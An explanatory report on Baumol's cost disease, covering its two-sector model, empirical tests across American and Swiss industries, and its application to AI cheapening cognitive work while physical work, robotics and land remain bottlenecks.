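# Baumol's cost disease and the rising economic weight of physical work that AI has not automated

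## How progress in one sector raises costs in another

Baumol's cost disease, or the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative cost of goods and services whose productivity (output per hour of work) grows more slowly than productivity elsewhere in the economy. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, yet barbers earn far more than they did then, because people in other trades have become much more productive and barbershops compete with those trades for staff. Haircuts have therefore become more expensive relative to shirts. The American economist William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s, and economists have since used it to explain the long rise in the cost of medical care, schooling and the arts. It also applies to AI, which may make one large kind of work much cheaper while another kind changes little.

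### The string quartet and the car factory

The idea grew out of asking why orchestras, opera houses and dance companies kept running deficits, even in good years. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, traced the problem to the technology of live performance. Output per hour across the whole economy had risen by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century, but in a concert hall it could hardly rise at all, because the audience pays for the performer's labour itself. Their best-known example, which New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* reprints, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Building a car takes fewer hours with every decade, but performing the quartet always takes a combined three hours of labour from its four players.

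Baumol (1995) went through the arithmetic again for health economists in *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*. If output per hour in car-making and car workers' wages both grow by 4 percent a year, the labour cost of a car stays the same. If the quartet's players also get 4 percent raises each year but give no more concerts than before, the labour cost of each concert rises by 4 percent a year. Raises of 2 percent would still increase it by 2 percent a year, and it would stay the same only if the players' wages never rose.

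Musicians' pay rises even though their output does not, because they could take other jobs. As New Music USA points out, players and actors are skilled workers, and an orchestra that let their pay fall too far behind other skilled jobs would run short of players. Musicians also have to meet a cost of living that depends on what people in more common occupations earn. Their pay has lagged, but it cannot stay flat for fifty years while everyone else's multiplies, unless the occupation is dying out.

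Luksetich's *Orchestras* summarizes the gloomy forecast that Baumol and Bowen drew from this. Orchestras would need subsidies to carry on as before, because their costs would outpace their earned income and donations would probably not grow fast enough to fill the "income gap".

Recording and broadcasting have made musicians far more productive, if output means listeners reached. Baumol accepted this but denied that it solved the problem of rising costs. A television broadcast combines transmission, which gets cheaper quickly, with a performance, which does not. As transmission gets cheaper, the performance takes up more of the budget, until the cost of broadcasting rises almost as fast as the cost of a live show. Cost disease can therefore occur within a single product as well as between industries, and a half-automated product can end up with nearly all of its cost in the part that has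 not been automated.

### Baumol's model of two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, generalised the example of the quartet and the car factory into a model of a whole economy. Its one essential premise is that economic activities fall into two types. Innovation and investment raise output per hour year after year in progressive activities, while improvements come only occasionally in stagnant ones (which the 1967 paper calls "nonprogressive"). Baumol thought that the difference lay in the role of labour. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can cut them. People judge teaching partly by the hours that go into it, so they see a class of fifty as a worse product. He acknowledged that the distinction was a matter of degree.

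The rest is simplification. Labour is the only cost. Workers in both sectors earn the same wage, since otherwise they would move. And that wage grows as fast as productivity in the progressive sector. Write L₁ and L₂ for the number of workers in the stagnant and the progressive sector, Y₁ and Y₂ for what they produce, a and b for fixed starting levels of productivity, and r for the yearly rate at which productivity grows in the progressive sector. At time t:

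Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ

wage = Weʳᵗ

The cost of one unit is the wage bill divided by the output:

C₁ = Weʳᵗ · L₁ / aL₁ = (W/a)eʳᵗ

C₂ = Weʳᵗ · L₂ / bL₂eʳᵗ = W/b

In the progressive sector the growth of wages and the growth of productivity cancel, and the unit cost is constant. In the stagnant sector nothing offsets the growth of wages, and the unit cost rises for ever. The relative cost is

C₁/C₂ = (b/a)eʳᵗ

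which grows at rate r without limit. The wage has dropped out of this last expression. Relative cost therefore takes the same path whether wages keep pace with productivity or not, so long as both sectors pay the same; the assumption about wage growth settles only the general level of prices.

What happens to the quantities depends on the buyers. Suppose first that a 1 percent rise in the relative price of concerts leads people to buy 1 percent fewer concerts relative to cars. They then go on dividing their spending between the two in the same proportion, and since labour is the only cost, the workforce stays divided in the same proportion too. Call the ratio of spending A. The ratio of outputs is

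Y₁/Y₂ = aA / beʳᵗ

and it falls towards zero. Baumol concluded that stagnant services tend to decline, and perhaps to vanish, unless demand for them is highly insensitive to price. That is stronger than this case supports. The same number of musicians play the same number of concerts as ever, and the ratio falls only because cars multiply. For concerts themselves to dwindle, buyers have to be more sensitive to price than this, so that money and workers drain out of the stagnant sector. It does happen. Baumol's examples from 1967 were the great country house, hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes, which had disappeared or shrunk to a luxury trade, and he expected amateurs to take over some of what professionals could no longer sell.

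Other services people will not give up. Demand for higher education barely responded to its price, and families wanted more of it as they grew richer; in other cases a government may keep a service going with subsidies. Suppose, then, that the two outputs keep a fixed ratio, and write K for (b/a)(Y₁/Y₂). With a total workforce of L, the model gives

L₁ = L · Keʳᵗ / (1 + Keʳᵗ)

L₂ = L / (1 + Keʳᵗ)

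growth rate of total output = r / (1 + Keʳᵗ)

As time passes, the stagnant sector's labor, L₁, approaches the whole workforce, while the progressive sector's labor, L₂, and the economy's growth rate approach zero. The growth rate is r, the rate at which productivity grows in the progressive sector, multiplied by 1/(1 + Keʳᵗ), the proportion of workers still in that sector.

A hypothetical economy of 100 workers, with 20 musicians and 80 car workers, shows how quickly this happens. In the first year, each musician produces one performance and each car worker produces one car, so a performance costs as much as a car. Car workers' productivity grows about 3.5 percent a year, doubling every 20 years, while musicians' productivity stays the same. The public buys one performance for every four cars, whatever the price.

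| Year | Cost of a performance, in cars | Musicians | Car workers | Performances | Cars | Yearly growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 133 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 1.7% |
| 60 | 8 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 267 | 1.2% |
| 80 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 320 | 0.7% |

After 80 years, four in five workers are musicians, and the share of all spending that goes to performances has risen from one-fifth to four-fifths. Economic growth has fallen to a quarter of its initial rate, even though car-making technology still improves as quickly as it did in the first year.

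After decades of studies, economists still disagree about how well the model fits real economies (Gray 2018, *Baumol's Cost Disease*). However, William Nordhaus's tests on US industry data confirmed its prediction about prices.

### Why "disease" is a poor name

But the same table also shows that people in year 80 have four times as many performances and four times as many cars as at the start. A performance still takes one worker as long as it did then. It costs 16 cars because cars have become easy to make.

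Baumol took some time to see the full implications of this. In an article for the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he recalled a handwritten note from the economist Joan Robinson, who had pointed out that if productivity is rising nearly everywhere, quickly or slowly, then nearly everything takes less human labour to make, and labour is the real cost of making anything. Such a society can have more of every product if it spends its income in different proportions. Baumol (2006), in *The Arts in the "New Economy"*, called the belief that it must cut back on the arts or on medicine a sort of money illusion. The cost disease is a symptom of getting richer, and Baumol added that it was negligible before the industrial era, when productivity hardly grew in any trade.

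Baumol quantified this in a 1995 lecture. Health care and education took less than 20 percent of US national spending in 1990. If their relative prices kept rising at the recent rate for 50 years, and the country kept consuming them in the same proportion to everything else, health care would take more than 35 percent by 2040 and education nearly 30, well over half of all spending between them. Baumol calculated that the output of every good and service, including those two, could still be more than 3.5 times as large as in 1990. That multiple is too high, since the 2 percent annual growth he assumed gives a factor of about 2.7 over 50 years, but his point holds. The two services would remain affordable despite their rising prices, and he compared them to a steering wheel whose price keeps rising while the rest of the car gets cheaper so fast that the whole car costs less every year.

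This optimistic sum is in some tension with the 1967 model. The lecture holds overall growth at 2 percent for simplicity, while in the model growth slows as workers move into the stagnant sector, as Baumol conceded in passing. In the 100-worker economy, the gains have a limit. Once everyone is a musician, there can be only 100 performances, five times the starting number, and because the ratio of cars to performances is fixed, the number of cars stops at 400. The limit is lower where the stagnant sector starts out larger. *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease*, from the physics blog Soft Machines, starts with goods and services at equal size, so the output of services can only double. Buyers in that model accept a changing mix, however, and the output of goods grows without limit. Progress in the stagnant sector raises the limit, and Baumol thought that nearly every service had some, however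 modest.

A society may be able to afford something that some of its households cannot, or that its government will not raise taxes to pay for. Baumol worried about this more than about the arithmetic of rising costs. When public budgets for schools and hospitals rise only as fast as general inflation, they buy a little less every year, and he suspected that this caused much of the shabbiness in public services.

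### Substitutes, complements and shares

The table makes the extreme assumption that people want performances and cars in a fixed ratio at any price. Relaxing it requires a measure of how readily buyers switch, called the elasticity of substitution (σ). This is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two things when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If beef becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to chicken, and households cut the ratio of beef to chicken they buy by 2 percent, σ is 2. Firms also have elasticities of substitution between the inputs they hire and buy.

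A share is the fraction of total income or spending that goes to one thing. A household that earns $3,000 a month and pays $900 in rent has a housing share of 30 percent. Whether σ is above or below 1 determines which way shares move when prices change.

When the elasticity of substitution between two things is below 1, they are complements, and a fall in the price of one raises the other's share of spending. Bricks and bricklayers are an example, because a builder cannot lay the same wall with more bricks and fewer hours of work. If a wall takes $100 of bricks and $100 of labour and the price of bricks halves, the wall costs $150, and the bricklayer's share of the cost rises from half to two-thirds on the same pay. When the elasticity is above 1, the two things are substitutes, as buses and taxis are for many trips across a city. Cheaper buses draw so many passengers that taxis' share of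 spending on travel falls.

The way the 100-worker economy divides its workers and spending depends on σ, which is 0 in the table. With σ at 1, there are 20 musicians in every year and performances keep a fifth of all spending. With σ at 2, fewer than two workers are still musicians by year 80. For any value of σ, a performance costs 16 cars in that year. Unequal productivity growth is therefore enough to raise a service's relative cost, but the service's share of the economy rises only if the goods are complements or buyers have some other reason to keep buying it, such as rising incomes.

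### Cognitive work in place of the car factory

Cognitive work is work that someone can do entirely through information, on a computer from anywhere, such as drafting a contract, writing software or analysing a scan. Physical work, which includes highly skilled jobs such as surgery, needs a person or machine to act in a particular place. If AI makes cognitive output cheap while physical work still needs people, cognitive work becomes the progressive sector and physical work the stagnant one.

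Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, brought Baumol's idea into the economics of AI. They treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation, and assume that the tasks in an economy are complements. Growth then depends less on the tasks an economy does well than on those that are essential and hard to improve. Economists call such a task a weak link, because having more of everything else cannot make up for a shortage of it. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, divide the economy as this report does, into an "intelligence" sector and a physical one, and argue that the two are complements. They give the example of a baseball batter, who cannot hit a ball that is out of reach however much brainpower he gains.

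The line between cognitive and physical work differs from Baumol's line between progressive and stagnant industries. Car-making, his example of a progressive industry, is physical work, while legal services, which he listed as stagnant, are largely cognitive, as is much of teaching. Much physical work also fails his 1967 test for stagnation, because customers do not want the labour for its own sake. A householder with a burst pipe wants it to stop leaking and does not care how many hours the plumber spends on it. Plumbing has stayed labour-intensive because every job is different and someone has to find the fault before fixing it, the reason Baumol gave in 1995 for car repair. A machine that could handle that variety would move plumbing into the progressive sector. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accordingly distinguishes AI for cognitive tasks from AI combined with advanced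 robots for physical ones.

Coey (2025) warns against using the cost disease to play down AI, because slow measured growth overall is compatible with the transformation of whole sectors and large gains in living standards. Applied to AI, Baumol's question is how expensive physical work becomes once cognitive work is cheap, how much of the economy's income and labour physical work absorbs, and whether it holds back growth for long or only until machines can do it.

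## What earlier productivity booms did to prices and shares

When Baumol published his model in 1967, he had a handful of examples to support it. By the end of the century, the United States had more than fifty years of accounts for each of its industries, and economists could check whether prices had risen faster in industries where productivity grew slowly, and whether economic growth had slowed as those industries expanded. Prices moved almost exactly as Baumol expected. Output and employment only partly matched the model, and the slowdown in growth was modest.

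### Fifty years of American industries

Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the model on data from 1948 to 2001 for 67 industries, which he also combined into 14 broad groups. He ran separate tests on 28 industries, mostly in manufacturing, whose output can be measured fairly well.

The tests are regressions of the form

x = c + γa + e

where a is the growth of an industry's productivity, x is the growth of something else in the same industry, such as its price, c is a constant and e is whatever the line leaves unexplained. Hartwig (2010), in *‘Baumol’s Diseases’*, repeated the exercise for Switzerland and set out the full equation, which also allows for differences between industries and periods. What matters is the coefficient γ. If it is −1 for prices, then an industry whose productivity grows 1 percentage point a year faster than another's sees its price grow 1 point a year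 more slowly.

| Growth of an industry's | γ if outputs keep a fixed ratio, as in Baumol's model | γ in the United States, 1948–2001 | γ in Switzerland, 1991–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| price | −1 | nearly −1 | −0.2 |
| real output | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| revenue (price × output) | −1 | about −0.3 | +0.5 |
| hours or jobs | −1 | about −0.3 | about −0.3 |

These figures are rounded averages over several versions of each regression. The American revenue figure and both figures for hours or jobs follow from the other rows, because revenue is price times output and hours are output divided by productivity.

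The prediction about prices held. Nordhaus concluded that "consumers capture virtually all the gains from technological change", since industries that cut their costs passed nearly all of the saving on to buyers. Outputs did not stay in a fixed ratio, because progressive industries grew faster in real terms. But this growth did not make up for their falling prices, so their share of revenue tended to shrink. A 1 percent fall in price brought 0.7 percent more sales by volume, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of roughly 0.7. American industries were therefore complements on average, though far from the fixed-ratio case in which musicians end up as four-fifths of the workforce. Progressive industries also tended to add hours and jobs more slowly, but Nordhaus found this only outside manufacturing.

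One weakness of the price test is that measurement errors alone can produce its result. Statisticians divide an industry's revenue by a price index to get its real output. If they miss an improvement in quality, they record too high a price and too little output, and therefore too little productivity growth. A single mistake then makes the industry look both stagnant and expensive. The 28 well-measured industries matter because they are less prone to this error.

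The prediction held only partly in Switzerland. Swiss industries with fast productivity growth cut their relative prices only slightly, so their share of revenue rose along with their share of real output. The gains must have gone largely to those industries' own workers and owners. Hartwig had at most 17 years of data, and only 11 for many industries, but the contrast shows that Baumol's price result depends on competition strong enough to make producers pass savings on to buyers.

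### How much the shift slowed growth

In Baumol's model, overall growth slows as stagnant industries take a larger share of the economy. Nordhaus compared growth under the early mix of American industries with growth under the late mix, and estimated that the shift slowed growth by 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

A longer and more careful set of data gives a figure just below that range. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, held the shares of 63 industries at their average for 1948 to 1952 and recalculated growth up to 2019. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain, actually grew by 0.57 percent a year, but would have grown by 0.81 percent with the old mix of industries. The extra 0.24 points a year would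 have made productivity 18 percent higher after seventy years. The loss peaked at 0.48 points a year in the 1980s and fell to 0.13 in the 2010s, rather than growing steadily as the 1967 model implies. Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol’s Cost Disease*, found a larger average loss of 0.4 points a year across a group of mostly rich countries between 1970 and 2015, about a fifth of their productivity slowdown, and expects the loss to shrink.

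Part of the explanation is that goods now make up only about a fifth of the American economy, which leaves little more to move into services. What happens next depends on the services themselves, whose productivity growth varies widely. Duernecker and colleagues divided them into two groups at the average rate of productivity growth. Output per unit of labour grew by 2.35 percent a year in the progressive group, which includes telecommunications, wholesale trade and trucking, and by 0.33 percent in the stagnant group, which includes hospitals, schools, law firms and restaurants. The performing arts, in a category with sports and museums, are in the progressive group. Between the first and second halves of the period, 15 of the 37 service industries changed groups, though most of these were small.

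Stagnant services became steadily dearer than progressive ones throughout. Their share of spending on services rose until about 1970 and then levelled off, even though the price gap was widening faster than before. Duernecker and colleagues account for this with two opposing forces:

stagnant spending / progressive spending = k · (price ratio)^(1 − σ) · C^ε

The price ratio is the price of stagnant services divided by that of progressive ones, C is the standard of living and k is a constant. The exponent ε is positive because households spend a larger share of their budgets on stagnant services as they get richer. In surveys of American households from 1999 to 2015, people with 1 percent more income spent 1.06 to 1.18 percent more on stagnant services and 1.01 to 1.07 percent more on progressive ones. But if σ is above 1, the two kinds of service are substitutes, and a rising price ratio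 shifts spending toward progressive services. The effect of rising incomes was larger before 1970, and the two effects roughly cancelled afterwards. If σ were below 1, the stagnant share should have climbed faster after 1970, when the price ratio rose faster, but it did not.

If σ stays above 1, growth cannot fall to zero in this model. If productivity in stagnant services barely improves, living standards rise more slowly, so rising incomes shift less spending towards those services. Their price also climbs faster, which drives more buyers away. Past some point, buyers move to progressive services and the economy ends up growing at the progressive rate. Stagnant services can dominate the economy only if their own productivity grows fast enough to keep overall growth well above zero.

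The word "stay" is the weak point. The estimate of σ comes from modest changes in the relative prices of very broad bundles, and a household that spends less on restaurants and more on streaming films may still find no replacement for a hip operation. The bundles also mix cognitive and physical work. The stagnant half includes law and teaching as well as nursing and bus driving, so the estimate doesn't measure substitution between cognitive and physical work.

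### When the customers are other firms

Baumol's examples are things that people buy for themselves, but banks, accountants and software companies sell much of their work to businesses. Oulton (2001), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, showed that selling to businesses can reverse the effect on growth.

Take an economy that makes only cars, from labour and business services, and suppose that the business services themselves need only labour. People want the cars and have no use for the services on their own. If productivity improves by 3 percent a year in car plants and by 1 percent in business services, and r is the proportion of all workers employed in business services, then the output of cars grows by

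3 + r × 1 percent a year

Moving workers from car plants into business services raises growth, from 3.2 percent when a fifth of the workforce is in services to 3.6 percent when three-fifths are. The improvement in car-making still applies to every car, and more of the work behind each car now also benefits from progress in services. By contrast, a worker who leaves the car plant for a barbershop no longer contributes to anything that improves by 3 percent.

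Car makers will shift from labour to business services on their own if the two are substitutes in car-making. Business services become more expensive relative to cars but cheaper relative to labour, and a car maker deciding how to build a car compares their price with that of labour.

Oulton estimated that the growth of finance and business services raised British productivity growth by 0.08 points a year, whereas Baumol's argument implied that it would lower it. Baumol told an interviewer that Oulton was right and that he had overlooked the point. But Oulton's argument holds only if productivity in business services rises at least a little. Using newer data, *The Growth Disease at 50* (Hartwig and Krämer, 2017) found that measured productivity in business services had fallen in all six large economies it studied. Britain's gain of 0.08 points became a loss of 0.12. Oulton had argued a year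 earlier that such falls were implausible, since they would mean that firms were becoming less efficient or forgetting what they knew, and he blamed the statistics. He may well be right, because consultancy is hard to measure. Yet when Hartwig and Krämer set the negative figures for finance and business services to zero, the overall shift between industries still slowed growth in every country except Germany, mainly because farming and manufacturing had shrunk.

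Oulton's argument matters for AI because so much cognitive work is done for other businesses. It also applies to physical work. Someone who repairs factory machines sells to firms, just as an accountant does, so workers moving into that trade need not slow growth as workers moving into hairdressing would.

### Farms, cotton mills and computers

Individual booms have turned out very differently from one another, which is not visible in the averages. American farming is the textbook case of a sector whose share of the economy shrank as its productivity rose. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), total factor productivity in agriculture grew by 3.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2021, roughly a tenfold gain, compared with 1.2 percent a year in private business as a whole. About two in five American workers farmed in 1900 and about one in fifty in 2000, while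 farming's share of national income fell from nearly 8 percent in 1930 to around 1 percent. Because people can eat only so much, they spend less on food when it gets cheaper. If the price of food halves and they buy a tenth more of it, their spending on food falls by 45 percent, and they can spend the savings on other things.

By contrast, the British cotton industry's share of the economy rose during the Industrial Revolution as its prices fell. Between 1786 and 1807 the price of fine cotton yarn fell by about four-fifths. Mills used roughly ten times as much raw cotton in 1800 as in the early 1770s, and the industry grew from less than 1 percent of national income to perhaps 7 or 8 percent by 1812. Most people had owned few clothes, and cheap cotton let them buy more and replace wool and linen. By the early nineteenth century, foreigners were also buying more than half of what the mills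 made, partly in place of cloth from Indian spinners and weavers. When a country leads in a traded product, that industry's share of its economy can therefore grow even if world spending on the product barely rises.

Costs fell steeply in both farming and cotton, but buyers responded differently. Their response can also change within an industry. When shirts first become cheap, people who own only one buy more, but once their wardrobes are full, further price cuts add few sales.

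Computers have shown both patterns within thirty years. TFP in the American computer and electronics industry grew by 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, a more than fortyfold gain. Jones and Tonetti tracked the share of private business income that went to computers as capital, meaning the return on the machines firms use. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Businesses have far more computing power than in 2000 and pay a smaller share of their income for it. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that computing and the rest of production are complements, an assumption behind their model of AI and growth.

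The fall supports that reading, but it is surprisingly small. If σ is constant, the ratio of an input's share to the share of all other inputs is proportional to its relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. As an illustration, if the relative price of computing fell tenfold after 2000 and σ was 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for tasks, the share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent. With the same price fall, a drop to 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.84, and a larger price fall would imply a σ even closer to 1. Both values of σ can be right, because firms kept giving computers new tasks, and each new task adds to the income that computers earn. In the late 1990s those new uses were enough to raise the share while prices were falling fast. The history of the share combines the effects of cheaper computing on old tasks and its spread to new ones, so it can't show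 the size of either effect separately.

### The AI investment boom

Since 2023, spending on computing has surged again. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) estimated that American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking was about 1.5 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of about 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022. AI alone accounted for about 0.8 percent of GDP. This split is approximate, because Epoch AI separated AI from ordinary office computing by projecting the earlier trend in spending on computers and attributing everything above it to AI.

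Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Rising spending alongside a falling price looks more like cotton than wheat. But an investment share differs from the income share that Jones and Tonetti tracked, and one can double while the other stays flat or falls.

Investment covers only the machines firms buy this year, while income from machines includes what all of them, old and new, earn this year. Suppose an economy has a national income of $1,000 and $75 worth of computers. The computers earn 40 percent of their value each year, which is $30, or 3 percent of national income. Firms spend $22.50 a year replacing worn-out or obsolete computers, then double that to $45 because they expect demand for AI to grow. Investment in computers immediately rises from 2.25 to 4.5 percent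 of national income, but the computers already in use still earn $30. By the following year, the stock of computers has grown to $97.50. If each dollar's worth earns as much as before, income from computers rises to $39, or 3.9 percent of national income. If the new capacity lowers the price of computing and earnings per dollar's worth fall by a third, that income is $26, or 2.6 percent, which is less than before the boom.

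The investment figures therefore measure how much money firms are willing to risk on AI, while the income share will measure how much that investment earns. The two also differ because much of the hardware is imported, so American spending on it can rise without an equal rise in American income. However, Epoch AI estimates that the statistics miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate recent GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

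### A shock outside the range of the record

Most of the regressions behind the cost disease compare industries whose productivity growth differs by a few percentage points a year. They are good evidence that such gaps move relative prices in a competitive economy, and there is little reason to doubt that larger gaps would too. It is much less safe to apply the estimates of σ to larger gaps, because buyers' response to a 10 percent fall in price is a poor guide to their response to a 99 percent fall, as cotton and computers both suggest. A business that can suddenly afford a thousand legal opinions a day may want only ten, or it may find uses for the rest that nobody considered at the old price.

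The size of the booming sector also matters. Computers earned less than 5 percent of business income even at their peak, so a boom in computing could barely affect what plumbers or nurses were paid. Farming employed a large part of the population, but its workers left over a century, often when farmers' children took other jobs, and they moved into factories and offices where demand for human labour was growing. Baumol's price formula assumes that workers can move between sectors until pay is equal. If AI took over most cognitive tasks within a decade, many office workers would be looking for work in physical trades that take years to learn, and pay in the two sectors could diverge widely before it became equal again.

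## Which work is physical, and how much of the economy it makes up

How crowded the physical trades would become depends on how many people do each kind of work now. Estimates of the physical share of American jobs range from about 30 percent to 63 percent, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define physical work.

### Where the line falls

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided tasks into cognitive and manual, and each of those into routine and non-routine. They called a task routine if a programmer could write down the rules for it in advance, as with bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. Writing a legal brief is non-routine cognitive work, and driving a lorry is non-routine manual work. The scheme suited the computers of the time, which could only follow rules that programmers had written. Language models learn from examples instead, so a machine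 can now write a legal brief without being given the rules for it.

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) assign work to the physical sector, rather than the intelligence sector, if the worker has to be there in person. Their physical sector includes every manual job and some highly cognitive ones, such as surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching. An AI system with all of a surgeon's knowledge still cannot remove an appendix without a physical means of operating on the patient.

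Most occupations mix cognitive and physical work, so the test works better on tasks than on job titles. In surgery, reading the scan and planning the operation are cognitive, and the cutting is physical. The cutting is still physical when the surgeon steers a robot's arms from a console, even one in another city, because a machine has to act on the patient. Restaurant cooking also combines a recipe, which is information, with physical work at the stove. Kording and Marinescu doubt that better recipes would add much, since they know of none that dramatically increases people's enjoyment of food.

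Laboratory work combines designing experiments and analysing data with the physical handling of samples. It also involves long waits for cells to grow, which neither kind of labour can shorten. Machines are starting to take over some of the handling. Rocking Robots' *IFR Global Sales of Service Robots Reaches 200,000 Units* reports that sales of diagnostic and laboratory robots grew 610 percent in 2024, though sales of all medical robots totalled only about 16,700 units.

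A task can count as physical without being especially hard to automate. Lorry driving is physical work because it happens on a particular stretch of road, but the engine does the heavy work, and the driver mostly watches the road, makes judgements and steers. Since the lorry already exists, automating the job takes sensors and software, while automating plumbing also takes a new kind of robot. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities.

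Courtroom advocacy may not be physical work. Advocates work with words, and many courts heard cases by video during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lawyers appear in person because of rules and custom, and the law determines who may speak in court, so a legislature could make advocacy virtual without any advance in robotics. Whether teaching is physical work depends on the pupil. An adult can learn accounting through a screen, but a class of 30 eight-year-olds needs someone in the room to keep them in their seats. Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that school districts that taught online during the pandemic got significantly worse results.

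### Labour, equipment, land and the human touch

Arguments about physical bottlenecks often treat as one four things that are scarce for different reasons. A dinner at a good sushi counter depends on all four. Slicing the fish is physical labour, the building and refrigerators are physical capital, and the tuna and the land under the restaurant are natural resources. Some customers also pay extra to watch a master at work, so the meal is partly a human-intrinsic service, which buyers value partly because a person performs it.

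The slicing is scarce only because machines cannot yet do it well, so a capable enough robot would end that scarcity, but not the others. Physical capital is scarce because it takes time and materials to build. Körding and Marinescu note that American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. Robots are capital too, so even with a perfect design for a robot cook, restaurants would be short of robot cooks until factories had made enough of them. In Körding and Marinescu's model, the physical sector therefore has its own stock of equipment, separate from its workers. They also cite a series in which the average price of an industrial robot falls from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. This is a decline of roughly 5 percent a year, while the price of AI at a given level of performance has been falling thirteenfold a year.

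Robots could build factories faster, and perhaps build more robots, so a shortage of capital can ease with time. A shortage of land is harder to ease, because machines can put taller buildings on a plot or farm it better, but they cannot add another plot to the same street. Better boats likewise catch more tuna only until the stock runs down.

The master who cuts fish at the counter is scarce because customers want to see a person do it. For them, a robot that cuts the fish just as well offers a different product. This kind of scarcity also exists outside physical work, since some people will want a human therapist even over the telephone. Kording and Marinescu's physical sector includes jobs with a "uniquely differentiated in-person output", so it combines work that needs hands with work that customers want a person to do. Dexterous robots would compete with plumbers but may not compete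 with concert pianists.

### Counting jobs, tasks and wages

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), a paper from the first months of the pandemic, gives the best-known estimate of how much work people can do remotely. It used surveys of American workers in nearly 1,000 occupations and excluded every occupation that met any of 15 conditions, such as spending most of the day on foot or wearing protective equipment for most of it. The remaining occupations accounted for 37 percent of American jobs and 46 percent of all wages. If hours are equal, the average job that can be done from home pays about 45 percent more than the average job that can't.

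Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label every task in the same government database of occupations, and 34 percent were labeled remote. That share is close to Dingel and Neiman's, but Barnett's results for whole occupations were much lower. Only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18 percent had all of their top three.

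These figures are consistent if remote tasks cluster in certain occupations but seldom make up all of an occupation's work. If the 34 percent of tasks that are remote were scattered at random, fewer than one occupation in 200 would have five remote tasks out of five, compared with about a third if those tasks were all concentrated in fully remote occupations. The real figure lies between the two because an occupation that is mostly desk work usually includes a task that must be done in person.

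| Source | What it counts | Physical share |
|---|---|---|
| Kording and Marinescu | Workers who need their feet or legs for the job | 30% |
| Kording and Marinescu | Workers who do not use a keyboard | 34% |
| Kording and Marinescu | Employment in manual occupations | 44% |
| Kording and Marinescu | Earnings in manual occupations | 30% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people cannot do entirely from home | 63% |
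| Dingel and Neiman | Wages in those jobs | 54% |
| Epoch AI | Tasks that people cannot do remotely | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations with such a task among their top five | 87% |

Part of the gap between Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent and Barnett's 13 percent comes from weighting. The 37 percent is a share of jobs, so occupations with more workers count for more, whereas the 13 percent counts each occupation once. Barnett at one point mistakenly describes the 37 percent as a share of occupations.

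Studies also use different standards, as Barnett points out. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what work could continue in an emergency. They applied their conditions to pre-pandemic surveys and classed 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which they thought sensible given how many schools were teaching online when they wrote. Reclassifying the teachers would lower their 37 percent figure by about six points. They call that figure an upper bound because their test excludes only occupations with an obvious obstacle to working from home. The test also makes mistakes in both directions. It classed childcare workers, photographers and ushers as able to work from home and travel agents as unable to, while Dingel and Neiman themselves judged the opposite in each case.

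Kording and Marinescu's estimates of the physical share are much lower, and probably too low for their own definition. A count of people who don't use keyboards leaves out surgeons and schoolteachers, two of the three examples they use to explain the physical sector. The 30 percent they use in their model is about half the share that Dingel and Neiman's figures imply.

The right measure depends on the question. Counting jobs helps estimate how many people might have to change trades, while looking at tasks helps estimate what AI could take over within a job. Wages come closest to measuring the weight of physical work in the economy, but they are only part of national income, because the owners of capital receive the rest. If workers as a group received 60 percent of national income, for example, the jobs that Dingel and Neiman classify as impossible to do from home would account for about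 a third of it. That third would still include pay for the paperwork that nurses and builders do. Physical work makes up a larger share of jobs in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do more than 40 percent of jobs from home in Sweden and Britain, but fewer than 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey.

### Moravec's paradox

The distinction between physical and cognitive work matters because machines may learn them at different times. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect this in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers at the time could play draughts well but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec argued that animals have been under evolutionary pressure to perceive and move for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both very well and without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because people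 are not very good at it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

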